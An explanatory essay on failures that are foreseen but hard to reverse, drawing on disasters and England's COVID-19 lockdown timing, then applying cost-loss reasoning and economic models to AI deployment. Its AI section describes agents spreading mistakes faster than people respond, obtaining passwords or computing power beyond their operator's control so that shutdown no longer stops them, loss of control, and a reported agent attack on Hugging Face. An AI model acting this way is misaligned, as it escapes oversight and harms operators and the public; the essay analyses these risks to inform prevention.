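# Foreseen failures that are hard to reverse: why forecasting outruns mitigation, and what this means for AI

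## What lies between foreseeing a failure and dealing with it?

A foreseen failure is one whose kind, place or likelihood people could state before it happened. Many foreseen failures still do great damage because nobody can do much about them once they have started. Most of the evidence on why this happens comes from floods, storms, epidemics and industrial accidents. People have also described several kinds of serious artificial intelligence (AI) failure in advance, but it is much less clear how anyone would stop or undo them.

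A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a volcano, a new virus, or a software fault. Onset is the moment a hazard becomes a failure in progress. Prevention is action before onset that makes the failure less likely or less harmful, such as building a sea wall. Treatment is action after onset that stops the failure or repairs its effects, such as pumping out flooded streets.

Whether a measure is prevention or treatment depends on what counts as the failure. A lockdown is prevention for a healthy person but treatment for a country where a virus is already spreading. Below, "treatment" has this second sense.

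The recoverable share is the fraction of the loss that treatment can still avert or restore after the failure begins. It is close to one when a company loses a file but has a backup, and zero when a person has drowned. A failure is hard to reverse when the recoverable share is small from the start or shrinks faster than people can respond.

### From forecast to action that works

Someone has to forecast the failure, and a warning has to reach the people who could do something about it. They then have to decide to act, and the action has to work. Lucy Pearson, a disaster researcher writing for the news site SciDev.Net, divides an early warning system into similar parts: knowledge of the risk, a technical monitoring and warning service, the communication of meaningful warnings to people at risk, and public readiness to act. Her list doesn't include whether the action works, which is often what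 matters most when a failure is hard to reverse.

Any link can break. Earthquakes defeat the forecast: seismologists know which regions are at risk, but they cannot predict the time, place and size of the next shock. (Even there a little warning helps. As Pearson describes, systems in Mexico City can pick up the first seismic wave from an earthquake more than 100 kilometres away, which gives the authorities a few seconds to shut off gas lines.)

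In the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the failure came one step later. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Centre in Hawaii detected the earthquake and telephoned government agencies in countries such as Indonesia and Thailand. Those countries had no emergency infrastructure for passing the message on, so it never reached the people on the coast.

The decision that follows a warning can also fail. Pearson describes a farmer who hears a flood warning but stays with the cattle, judging the flood a smaller risk than losing a livelihood. In 1985, officials delayed evacuation below the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz, although scientists had mapped the danger. Even when everyone hears a warning and acts on it, the loss can still happen, as it does to houses in the path of a cyclone.

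A warning that nobody acts on is a different problem from a failure that has no good treatment, though people often confuse the two. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if everybody had responded promptly and sensibly. In the 2004 tsunami, many people could have walked to high ground. When another great tsunami threatened Pacific islands in 2011, better-coordinated warnings gave many people time to do so. The 2004 disaster was therefore largely a failure of communication, and better communication was a large part of the remedy. But even a clear warning can't move a house out of a cyclone's path, so the remedy there has to come earlier, in where and how people build.

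Confusing the two problems can lead a government to spend money on better forecasts when the existing ones were adequate, or an inquiry to blame officials for hesitating when none of their options was any good. The two problems can also occur together and make each other worse. The less treatment can do after onset, the more important it is that someone acts on the warning beforehand.

### What makes a failure hard to reverse

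Six mechanisms account for most of the difficulty, and a single disaster usually involves several.

The most familiar obstacle is that the problem grows faster than the response. In the early weeks of an epidemic, each infected person infects more than one other, so cases double at a fairly steady interval while officials are still counting, meeting and drafting orders. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated that each person with COVID-19 in England at first infected 2.8 others on average.

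A process can also sustain itself, so that removing the original cause no longer stops it. Care homes were an example in the same epidemic. The virus came in from outside, but outbreaks then kept going because staff and residents are necessarily in close contact. Knock and colleagues found that infections among residents continued to rise during the first lockdown, when the epidemic in the wider community was already shrinking. In their model, halving contact between residents and the general population made little difference to deaths in the homes. The model treats all the care homes in a region as one unit and reproduces the peak in deaths poorly, so its exact numbers are uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible, and care homes accounted for about 28% of England's COVID-19 deaths up to August 2020.

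Disaster warnings save lives but do far less to protect buildings. Bangladesh now gives people 48 hours' warning of a cyclone, enough to reach a shelter. According to Pearson, Cyclone Bhola killed 300,000 people there in 1970 and Cyclone Sidr killed 3,000 in 2007, though the storms differed, so the warning system doesn't account for the whole difference. Pearson notes that people can do little to protect infrastructure once they are warned of a sudden disaster, but a hazard that builds over days or months leaves time to strengthen buildings and put up barriers.

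Releasing software can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry worm used the tool to spread through hospitals and companies around the world. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but it protected only the computers whose owners had installed it.

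Sometimes people depend on the thing they need to withdraw. A doctor may find that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are harming a patient who has taken them for years. The doctor cannot just stop the prescription, because abrupt withdrawal can cause seizures. The dose has to come down over weeks or months, and the drug keeps harming the patient in the meantime.

Finally, mitigation may itself do harm. Lockdowns slowed the virus, but they also closed schools and businesses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) criticised all four UK governments for not scrutinising enough how lockdown would affect children, vulnerable people and the economy. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, the statisticians Wood and Wit (2021) put the health burden that followed the 2008 economic shock at a minimum of about 9 million lost years of life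 for the UK population, against roughly 3 million for a COVID-19 epidemic with minimal countermeasures. The 9 million comes from a widening gap in life expectancy between richer and poorer people, and how much of that gap the 2008 shock caused is debatable. Wood and Wit offer the figure as an indication of risk, not a forecast of the harm from lockdowns. Even on a much lower estimate, the people deciding on a lockdown faced harm whether or not they imposed one.

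### How delay multiplies harm

Of the six mechanisms, growth is the one that a formula captures well. The response lag is the time from onset to the first effective treatment, and it includes detection, decision and execution. If harm doubles at a constant interval, then

harm at the end of the lag = harm at onset × 2^(response lag ÷ doubling time)

If harm doubles every two days, it doubles four times during an eight-day lag, growing 16-fold, and twice during a four-day lag, growing fourfold. Halving the lag therefore cuts the harm to a quarter. Saving the same four days would make almost no difference if harm doubled every year, because the gain from a faster response depends on how the time saved compares with the doubling time.

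The formula also shows why the recoverable share can seem high until very late. Suppose that harm starts at 1 unit, doubles every two days and would stop by itself at 32 units, and that treatment halts further growth but restores nothing. Treatment on day four still averts 28 of the 32 units, or 88%. On day eight it averts half, and on day ten it averts nothing. Half of the harm occurs in the last two days, so for most of the period an observer who looks only at the harm so far sees a small problem.

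Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, described this difficulty to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Around 12 March 2020, the UK had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. Whitty said people were "really not able to conceptualise" how quickly such numbers would become very large. At the growth rate researchers later estimated for England, about 21% a day, 590 cases would grow to roughly 2,200 in a week and 8,500 in two.

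The formula assumes a constant doubling time and a treatment that stops growth completely on the day it begins. Real epidemics slow as people grow cautious or become immune, and real measures work only partially. The COVID-19 epidemic in England is a good test of how much these complications matter, because several groups have estimated how much difference a week's delay made.

### What one week was worth in March 2020

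The first COVID-19 death in England occurred on 5 March 2020. A week later the government told people with a cough or fever to isolate themselves. On 16 March it announced voluntary measures, including social distancing and quarantine for households with a case, and on 23 March it announced a mandatory lockdown.

The lag was partly due to poor detection. According to BBC health editor Hugh Pym's summary of the Inquiry's account, the policy of containing the virus had failed by 12 March, but the government's scientific advisers did not recommend a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. The decision was also delayed because Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment.

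In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its conclusions on how the four UK governments had handled the pandemic. It found that the mandatory lockdown should have been imposed a week earlier, and cited modelling in which doing so led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. The Inquiry rejected the view that the lockdown was a mistake, because by 23 March the governments had no acceptable alternative. But it found that they had put themselves in that position, and that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

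The figure of 23,000 comes from a model by Knock and colleagues, a group centred on Imperial College London. The model divides the population of each English region by age and tracks how many people are susceptible to the virus, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, recovered, in hospital or dead. The researchers fitted it to data on deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy and test results. They then changed the lockdown date in the model and ran it again.

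The model estimated 48,600 deaths in the first wave with the actual dates and 25,600 with action a week earlier. The difference is the Inquiry's figure of 23,000. The 95% credible interval for the earlier date, which is the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, is 15,900 to 38,400 deaths. Compared with 48,600, that is a saving of about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

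In the model, delaying the lockdown by another week resulted in 132,800 deaths. The timing of the lockdown's end mattered much less than the timing of its start. Extending it by two weeks would have prevented an estimated 8,300 deaths before December, roughly a third of the number prevented by starting a week earlier. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown might have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn measures had also come sooner.

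Two kinds of objection followed, one of them about how the Inquiry presented the number. Its executive summary stated that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. In February 2026, Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, replied in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording overstated the certainty of the result. He had also checked with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, what the simulation had changed. The model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for both sets of measures combined, but the summary had attributed it to the mandatory lockdown alone.

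In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive. He maintained that the finding on timing stood, because it rested on all the evidence and the model only illustrated it. Hallett had said more cautiously, in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, that the delay "may have cost lives".

The correction matters little for estimating the harm done by delay, because the growth formula describes a week's delay of all the measures together. It matters much more for judging whether compulsion was necessary, because the simulation never separated the legal order from the advice that came before it.

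The other, more fundamental objection comes from Wood and Wit, who rebuilt the model of Knock and colleagues. In the original, the rate of transmission could change direction only at 12 chosen dates, most of them dates of government announcements or measures. Wood and Wit's main change was to estimate from the data when those changes occurred. They also corrected some of the disease timings.

In their version the reproduction number R, the average number of people each case infects, had probably fallen below one some days before the lockdown, which would mean infections were already declining when it began. They concluded that the original model is not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died under a different timetable. They added that lockdowns may still have had an effect.

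A separate analysis, *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021), supports the same conclusion. It used the dates of deaths and what doctors knew about how long fatal cases last to estimate when those people had caught the virus. Fatal infections appeared to peak before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown. In Sweden, which never imposed a full lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later than in the UK. The method assumes that infections rose and fell smoothly, so it would make a sharp drop on one particular day look more gradual than it was, but it needs far fewer assumptions than a model with hundreds of compartments.

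Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also set out to avoid the assumptions of large models. They treated each day's new cases as a fixed multiple of the previous day's and let that multiple change twice, once after the voluntary measures and once after the lockdown. Cases at first grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day, doubling about every 3.6 days. The factor then fell to about 1.06, and later to 0.96, at which point the epidemic was shrinking. The change they attribute to the lockdown became visible in the case counts only between 3 and 7 April, ten days or more after the lockdown took effect. Infection takes time to produce symptoms and a test result, so the counts ministers saw in mid-March were also out of date.

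In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, moving all the measures a week earlier cut confirmed cases by 74%, and moving them two weeks earlier cut cases by 93%. The growth formula gives almost identical answers. With a doubling time of 3.6 days, cases multiply by about 3.8 in seven days, so acting a week sooner should remove 74% of them, and acting two weeks sooner should remove 93%. This agreement is to be expected, because their model is essentially the growth formula applied to data. It confirms that the arithmetic holds for a realistic epidemic curve, but it cannot confirm that government measures caused the curve to bend, which Arnold and colleagues assume.

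Arnold and colleagues estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved more lives than the Inquiry's figure suggests, with about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, 21,000 of them in hospitals. They consider the hospital figure more reliable. To get the total, they applied a single fatality ratio to all cases, which implies that deaths in care homes would have fallen as steeply as deaths elsewhere. That is doubtful because outbreaks in care homes sustained themselves, and it may explain part of the gap between their figure of 74% and Knock and colleagues' figure of just under half. When a mechanism of irreversibility operates alongside growth, acting earlier prevents less harm than the formula predicts.

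The study also found that acting a week earlier would have shortened the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. So delay let the virus spread and also prolonged the lockdown, which does harm of its own. This gives people who worry mainly about the damage from lockdowns a reason to want early action too.

Some critics reject this reasoning entirely. An opinion piece in the online magazine UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. It also cites a study in which countries that adopted lockdown policies earlier did not have lower excess deaths. These findings fairly challenge the view that legal orders caused most of the reduction in deaths. They are weaker evidence about how much a week's delay mattered in England, because an average across countries mixes early orders with late ones, and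 orders that changed behaviour with orders that came after people had already changed it.

How much harm the delay did depends on what stopped the growth. If the lockdown did, the Inquiry's figure is about right for the harm of delaying the lockdown. If it was mostly the voluntary measures of 16 March, the harm came from delaying those measures, and a compulsory order might never have been necessary, as the Inquiry itself accepts. If people were mostly reacting to the news on their own, an earlier announcement would have brought forward only part of the change in behaviour, and every estimate here is too high.

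To the extent that policy changed behaviour at all, it seems clear that acting a week sooner would have saved lives, because cases were doubling every three or four days and the epidemic would have been much smaller. The number of lives is less certain: ten thousand to thirty-odd thousand is a reasonable reading of the models, but by Wood and Wit's argument even that range is more than the evidence supports.

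### Which mechanisms could apply to AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that a developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can change or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone can copy, run and alter it. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Both hosted and open-weight models can act as agents, so these categories overlap, as do the ways a failure could become hard to reverse.

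With AI agents, the obvious worry is that a failure will grow faster than people can respond. An agent can repeat a mistake across thousands of files, or start further agents, within minutes, while people still need time to read logs and hold meetings before they can detect the failure, decide what to do and act. This worry is no longer hypothetical, because in July 2026 agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear how fast such a failure would double, and without a doubling time the growth formula gives no number. The formula does show that it would be useful to measure how long the people in charge take to respond compared with how fast the failure spreads.

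An agent could also start a process that sustains itself. If it obtained passwords or computing power that its operator does not control, shutting down the original run would no longer stop the process, much as keeping visitors away did not end an outbreak inside a care home. In the extreme case, known as loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. More ordinary damage can also be permanent, such as when an agent deletes records that nobody backed up.

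Hosted models look the most treatable, because the provider can switch them off. The main obstacle is more likely to be dependence. If hospitals, banks and software companies rely on a model for their daily work, withdrawing it harms them immediately, while the provider may not yet know how serious the fault is. Dependence therefore makes the treatment itself harmful, which encourages the provider to delay. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done or correct what it has told people, and the provider can't withdraw copies that others run from stolen parameters.

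With open-weight models, the main obstacle is copying. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want the faulty one can keep it or remove its safeguards. Even a very fast response from the developer helps little, because the copies are already on other people's machines. The failure then has to be treated outside the model, as with EternalBlue, where only the computers that the tool could attack were left to repair.

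## When is it right to act before a failure is certain?

A road authority hears that there is a 20% chance of ice. Sending out the gritting lorries costs money whether or not the road freezes, and keeping them in the depot risks accidents. Weather forecasters have studied this kind of decision since the 1950s. Their answer, the cost-loss rule, also works for much larger failures, but its simplest version leaves out treatment, later warnings and the harm that prevention can do.

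### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of prevention, L the loss if the failure happens and nobody has prepared for it, and p the probability of the failure. Suppose for now that prevention averts the whole loss and that no treatment exists. People who act pay C every time. People who don't act pay L only when the failure happens, which comes to pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

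p > C ÷ L

The break-even probability is C ÷ L, the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies the same rule to ice on roads. The rule is exact only if the forecast is well calibrated, meaning that ice forms on about 10% of the nights given a 10% chance.

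The break-even probability is often low. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the typical range of C ÷ L for severe weather. A person whose ratio is 0.05 should act on a forecast of 6%, and 94 times out of 100 the severe weather won't come. Most sensible precautions against severe weather turn out to be unnecessary, so a long record of unnecessary precautions doesn't show that the policy behind them was bad.

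Under this rule, forecasts are worth most to people whose cost-loss ratio equals the ordinary frequency of the event, according to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. Someone with a far lower ratio should always take the precaution, and someone with a far higher ratio should never take it. A more accurate forecast helps only if it can move p across the break-even probability.

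The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, which suits a road authority that makes the same choice every winter night. But a country may face a particular catastrophe only once, so it can't make up the loss later. People who care especially about avoiding ruin should act at a lower probability than the rule gives, unless the precaution carries a similar risk.

### What treatment does to the threshold

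If treatment costs T and the recoverable share is r, a failure that nobody prevented costs (1 − r)L + T. The break-even probability becomes

C ÷ ((1 − r)L + T)

Take a loss of 100, prevention that costs 5 and treatment that costs 2. Only the recoverable share differs between the rows below.

| Recoverable share | Cost of an unprevented failure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 42% |
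| 0.7 | 32 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 52 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 5% |

The same forecast can therefore justify opposite decisions. At a 20% chance of failure, waiting costs 2.4 on average if treatment can recover nine tenths of the loss, which is less than the 5 that prevention costs. If treatment can recover only a tenth, waiting costs 18.4 on average, and prevention is the better choice. So even a government that knows the probability of failure, p, exactly needs some estimate of r, the share of the loss that treatment can recover.

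Treatment has to be very good before it is a reason to ignore a substantial risk. In the table, the threshold falls by 32 percentage points as the recoverable share drops from 0.9 to 0.5, but by only about 4 more as the share drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

A slower response lowers the recoverable share, which lowers the threshold for acting. In the earlier example of harm that doubles every two days, starting treatment on day eight instead of day four lowers the break-even probability from about 34% to 10%, given the costs used here. An organisation that takes longer to detect and stop failures should therefore start preventing them at a lower probability than a faster organisation with the same forecasts.

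Nobody knows r exactly beforehand, and overestimating it can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose again that p is 20%. If people wait because they believe treatment will recover 90% of the loss, but it recovers only 10%, they lose 18.4 on average, compared with 5 if they had acted. If they act because they believe treatment will recover only 10%, but it would have recovered 90%, they lose 5, compared with an average of 2.4 if they had waited. Someone who thinks the two values of r are equally likely should use their average, 0.5, and act.

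Prevention is rarely complete either. If a measure halves the chance of failure instead of eliminating it, the break-even probability doubles, so in the case with little treatment it rises from about 5% to 11%.

### Waiting for a warning

There is often a third choice, which is to hold prevention in reserve until a warning comes. Let d be the chance that, if a failure is on its way, a warning arrives and people act on it before onset. Leaving out false alarms, waiting costs on average

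p(dC + (1 − d)((1 − r)L + T))

With a failure probability of 10% and a recoverable share of 0.1, acting now costs 5. Waiting costs 9.2 − 8.7d, where d is the probability that the warning works, so waiting costs less only if the warning works more than about 48% of the time. At a failure probability of 20%, that threshold rises to 77%.

The number d covers every step from detecting a hazard to completing the response. A monitoring system might detect 90% of coming failures, but if the people in charge act in time on only half of its warnings, d is 0.45 and waiting is the wrong choice in this example. The 2004 tsunami showed that d can be close to zero for most of the people at risk even when detection succeeds.

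False alarms make waiting less attractive. If f is the chance that a warning sets off prevention when no failure was coming, false alarms add (1 − p)fC to the expected cost of waiting. For waiting to be the better choice, the warning has to work 59% of the time when f is 0.2 and 74% of the time when f is 0.5. If f is 1, a warning always comes, and waiting is no better than acting at the start.

Prevention may also cost more at short notice. If it costs 10 instead of 5 and there are no false alarms, the required value of d hardly changes, because people pay the higher price only in the rare case of a real threat. But if prevention costs 10 and the chance of a false alarm is 0.5, waiting costs more than acting now, even if the warning never misses a real threat.

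False alarms can also affect whether people follow later warnings. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add the compliance rate, the share of warnings that people follow, to the cost-loss calculation. If this rate is fixed, the best probability threshold for a warning is still C ÷ L. If it falls after many false alarms, the forecaster has a reason to warn somewhat less often, even though that means missing some real events.

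### Option value

Another advantage of waiting is that people may learn something. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out what this is worth when a decision can't be reversed. They considered whether to develop natural land when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Claude Henry developed the same idea that year.

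Suppose a dam in a wild valley will bring a net gain of 20 if the valley is unremarkable and a net loss of 15 if it is valuable, with equal odds. Building now is worth 2.5 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it. But suppose a survey next year will show which kind of valley it is, and a year's delay would reduce the gain to 16. Waiting for the survey and building only if the valley is unremarkable is worth 8 on average. The information adds 7.5 to the average by removing an even chance of losing 15, while the delay reduces it by 2.

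Economists call the value of that information quasi-option value. It is positive even for someone who doesn't mind risk, but it disappears if the dam can be removed at no cost or if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. The OECD likewise explains that uncertainty and irreversibility don't create this value without an opportunity to learn.

Option value supports precaution in the valley because nobody can reverse the dam, but it can also favor delaying prevention, which can be irreversible too. A government can't recover the money it spends on a sea wall, and the OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of equipment that owners cannot easily convert to another use. Benefits that people give up in the meantime are also lost, such as the months of school that children missed during lockdowns. If a government might learn next year that the sea is rising more slowly than it feared, option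 value is a reason to delay the wall.

It helps to consider which step is harder to reverse and whether waiting would teach people more about the risk. Delaying an open-weight AI model by three months means losing three months of benefits, but the developer can still publish it afterwards. Once the model is published, the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. This difference is a reason to delay mainly if the three months would reveal something about the risk.

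### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle is an older and looser answer to the same question. Under its strong form, regulators should stop an activity that might cause serious harm unless its supporters can show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that this forbids every available choice, because a ban can also cause serious harm. Banning a new medicine leaves patients untreated, and giving up nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some hazards, usually vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook the rest.

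One reply is to defend a weaker principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein accepts this version, but it gives little guidance on when to act. In terms of the cost-loss rule, it means that p doesn't have to be 100% before people act, but it doesn't specify how high p has to be.

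The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a more specific reply in 2006. He proposed choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable. Under those conditions, the principle does favor one option. Sunstein himself later supported extra precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harms, as long as regulators also count the risks of precaution.

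I think his objection defeats the strong principle but not the break-even calculation, because C already includes any harm that prevention causes. The practical mistake is to count only the direct expense. If prevention costs 5 and also means losing benefits worth 20, the threshold in the case with little treatment rises from 5% to 27%.

How much people would give up is especially contentious for advanced AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching a superintelligent AI now with never launching it. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, and supposes that a successful launch would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. On that assumption, launching increases the life expectancy of people alive today unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40.

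This break-even threshold depends almost entirely on the enormous benefit forgone by not launching. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to 33%. The calculation also counts only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to the future generations that an extinction would prevent. It compares launching with never launching, which is an extreme alternative. When Bostrom allows for a delay during which safety research lowers the risk, many of his cases favour waiting, though usually for less than ten years. The longest waits come when safety research progresses at a moderate-to-slow rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

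Critics dislike both the conclusion and the framing. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter complains that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and is nearly irrelevant to policy. The reply is that the analysis isolates one ethical view, which may be only part of a more plausible one. On that reading, the 97% figure usefully shows that delay has victims but is a poor guide to how much risk anyone should accept.

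### What economic models of AI adoption conclude

Economists have mostly studied this timing question by asking how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors that have switched cannot go back.

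A sector should adopt, roughly, when

gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × total loss from being stuck

The chance of being stuck corresponds to 1 − r in the break-even formula. In the model's numerical example, that chance is one half, the probability that a disaster is coming at all is 20%, and the average wait if one is coming is 20 years, so the risk starts at 1% a year. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

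The best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first, in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up later. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6% and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when its damages would exceed the output it produces. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, so faster growth increases the harm from being stuck with it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay gives up relatively little. In sectors where damages are smaller than output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

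The long delays also depend on how reversible adoption is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, reducing the chance of being stuck with the technology from a half to a tenth, with everything else the same, cuts the time to full adoption to about 22 years in the slower-growth case and 34 in the faster one. Making a technology easier to withdraw can therefore partly substitute for adopting it slowly. Nobody has measured the probability or size of the disaster, so these figures shouldn't be read as forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves advise caution.

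Without regulation, firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The break-even formula also implies that firms act too late. In the example with little treatment, society should act when the probability of failure reaches about 5%, but a company that bears a fifth of the unrecovered loss and all the cost of prevention and treatment would wait until it reached 25%. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. A single tax on all sectors may fail because the most harmful uses can be among the most profitable, as with disinformation on social media. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can help in that case.

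All of this assumes that people learn about the danger simply because time passes. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher make the same assumption, which he calls independent learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces it with learning by doing, in which a regulator is more likely to discover a harm if more people use the technology and learns nothing just by waiting.

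Suppose, in a two-period version of this model without discounting, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 52% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 2 per period. Someone who could never learn whether AI is harmful would reject it, because it loses an average of 0.04 per period. If adoption is reversible, it is worth adopting AI everywhere in the first period, finding out for certain whether it is harmful, and continuing only if it isn't, which gains 0.44 on average. If adoption is irreversible, adopting everywhere loses an average of 0.08 over the two periods, but adopting in half the economy and expanding if no harm appears still gains 0.07.

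The table shows how learning affects first-period adoption, according to Gans. Here, an optimist expects AI to do more good than harm, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Everyone adopts faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Through laboratory tests or time | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

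Which row applies depends on the harm. Economic Policy's summary of the work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as effects that are hard to assess without real use. Laboratory tests of a chatbot can't show how a whole school system will adjust to it. For many ordinary harms, the case for learning by doing seems strong.

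The case for learning by doing is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Gans assumes that a harm can become apparent in time for the regulator to respond, and that the damage in the first period is tolerable. Limited use can provide that warning if small failures usually come before large ones. But if the first clear sign of a danger is the catastrophe itself, wider use increases the risk and the lesson comes too late to help. Gans also finds that investing in ways to reduce harm can lower the value of learning by doing, because it leaves less damage for the knowledge to prevent.

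In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by using it and as time passes. A company can scale the technology up but never back down, and it gains more from success, or loses less from failure, than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who doesn't know what the company knows can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may scale in each period and changes as evidence arrives.

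The reasoning is that the company usually wants to go faster than society would like, so a cap restrains it. If it voluntarily stays below the cap, it probably has private reasons to be careful, and its caution benefits society too. The result doesn't determine how high the cap should be or how to enforce it. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo also judged that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments had been premature because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm. The July attack on Hugging Face weakens that evidence, although it doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have been right.

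Companies deciding whether to install AI face a smaller version of this problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds that a company can delay full deployment when it expects faster progress, because a better system will soon be available and the one it installs today may be hard to upgrade. A pilot lets the company learn without committing. This reason to wait is unrelated to public harm, so it may delay some risky deployments but not others.

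Besides producing information, delay can give people time to build better prevention. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies an AI developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It must also reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't overtake it. The developer can shift computing power from building stronger models to safety research, but nobody knows how much that research lowers the risk.

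In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety work, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, or about 17 months for all of them. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough, and the developer must break one of the two promises.

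A developer could do the safety research first and then follow the full-speed path, while using its growing supply of computing power to continue safety work. At the lowest research productivity for which this plan can meet promised limits on both risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full speed at the assumed productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. They still show why promises to limit risk and delay may be incompatible.

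### When people disagree about the probability

The models require a value for the probability p, and people disagree widely about it for the worst AI failures. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey of AI experts with a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk. Gan's scenario uses 75% for an irreversible loss of control during a rapid takeoff. These figures describe different events over different periods, but they give an idea of the range. Existing methods for estimating such probabilities have not settled the disagreement.

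People don't always need to agree on the probability of a failure to agree on whether to act. If the break-even probability is 5%, people who believe 10% and people who believe 75% should both act. If it is 42%, only the second group should. The less treatment can recover, the lower the break-even probability, and the more of the competing estimates exceed it. Arguing about what prevention would cost and whether it would work may then be more useful than arguing about whether the risk is 10% or 75%.

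This has a limit, because a very large L makes the threshold tiny. If the loss is a million and prevention costs 5, with no treatment, the break-even probability is 0.0005%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, so almost any frightening story could seem to exceed that threshold. Whether to act then depends mostly on whether the precaution lowers the risk and whether it creates another risk of similar size.

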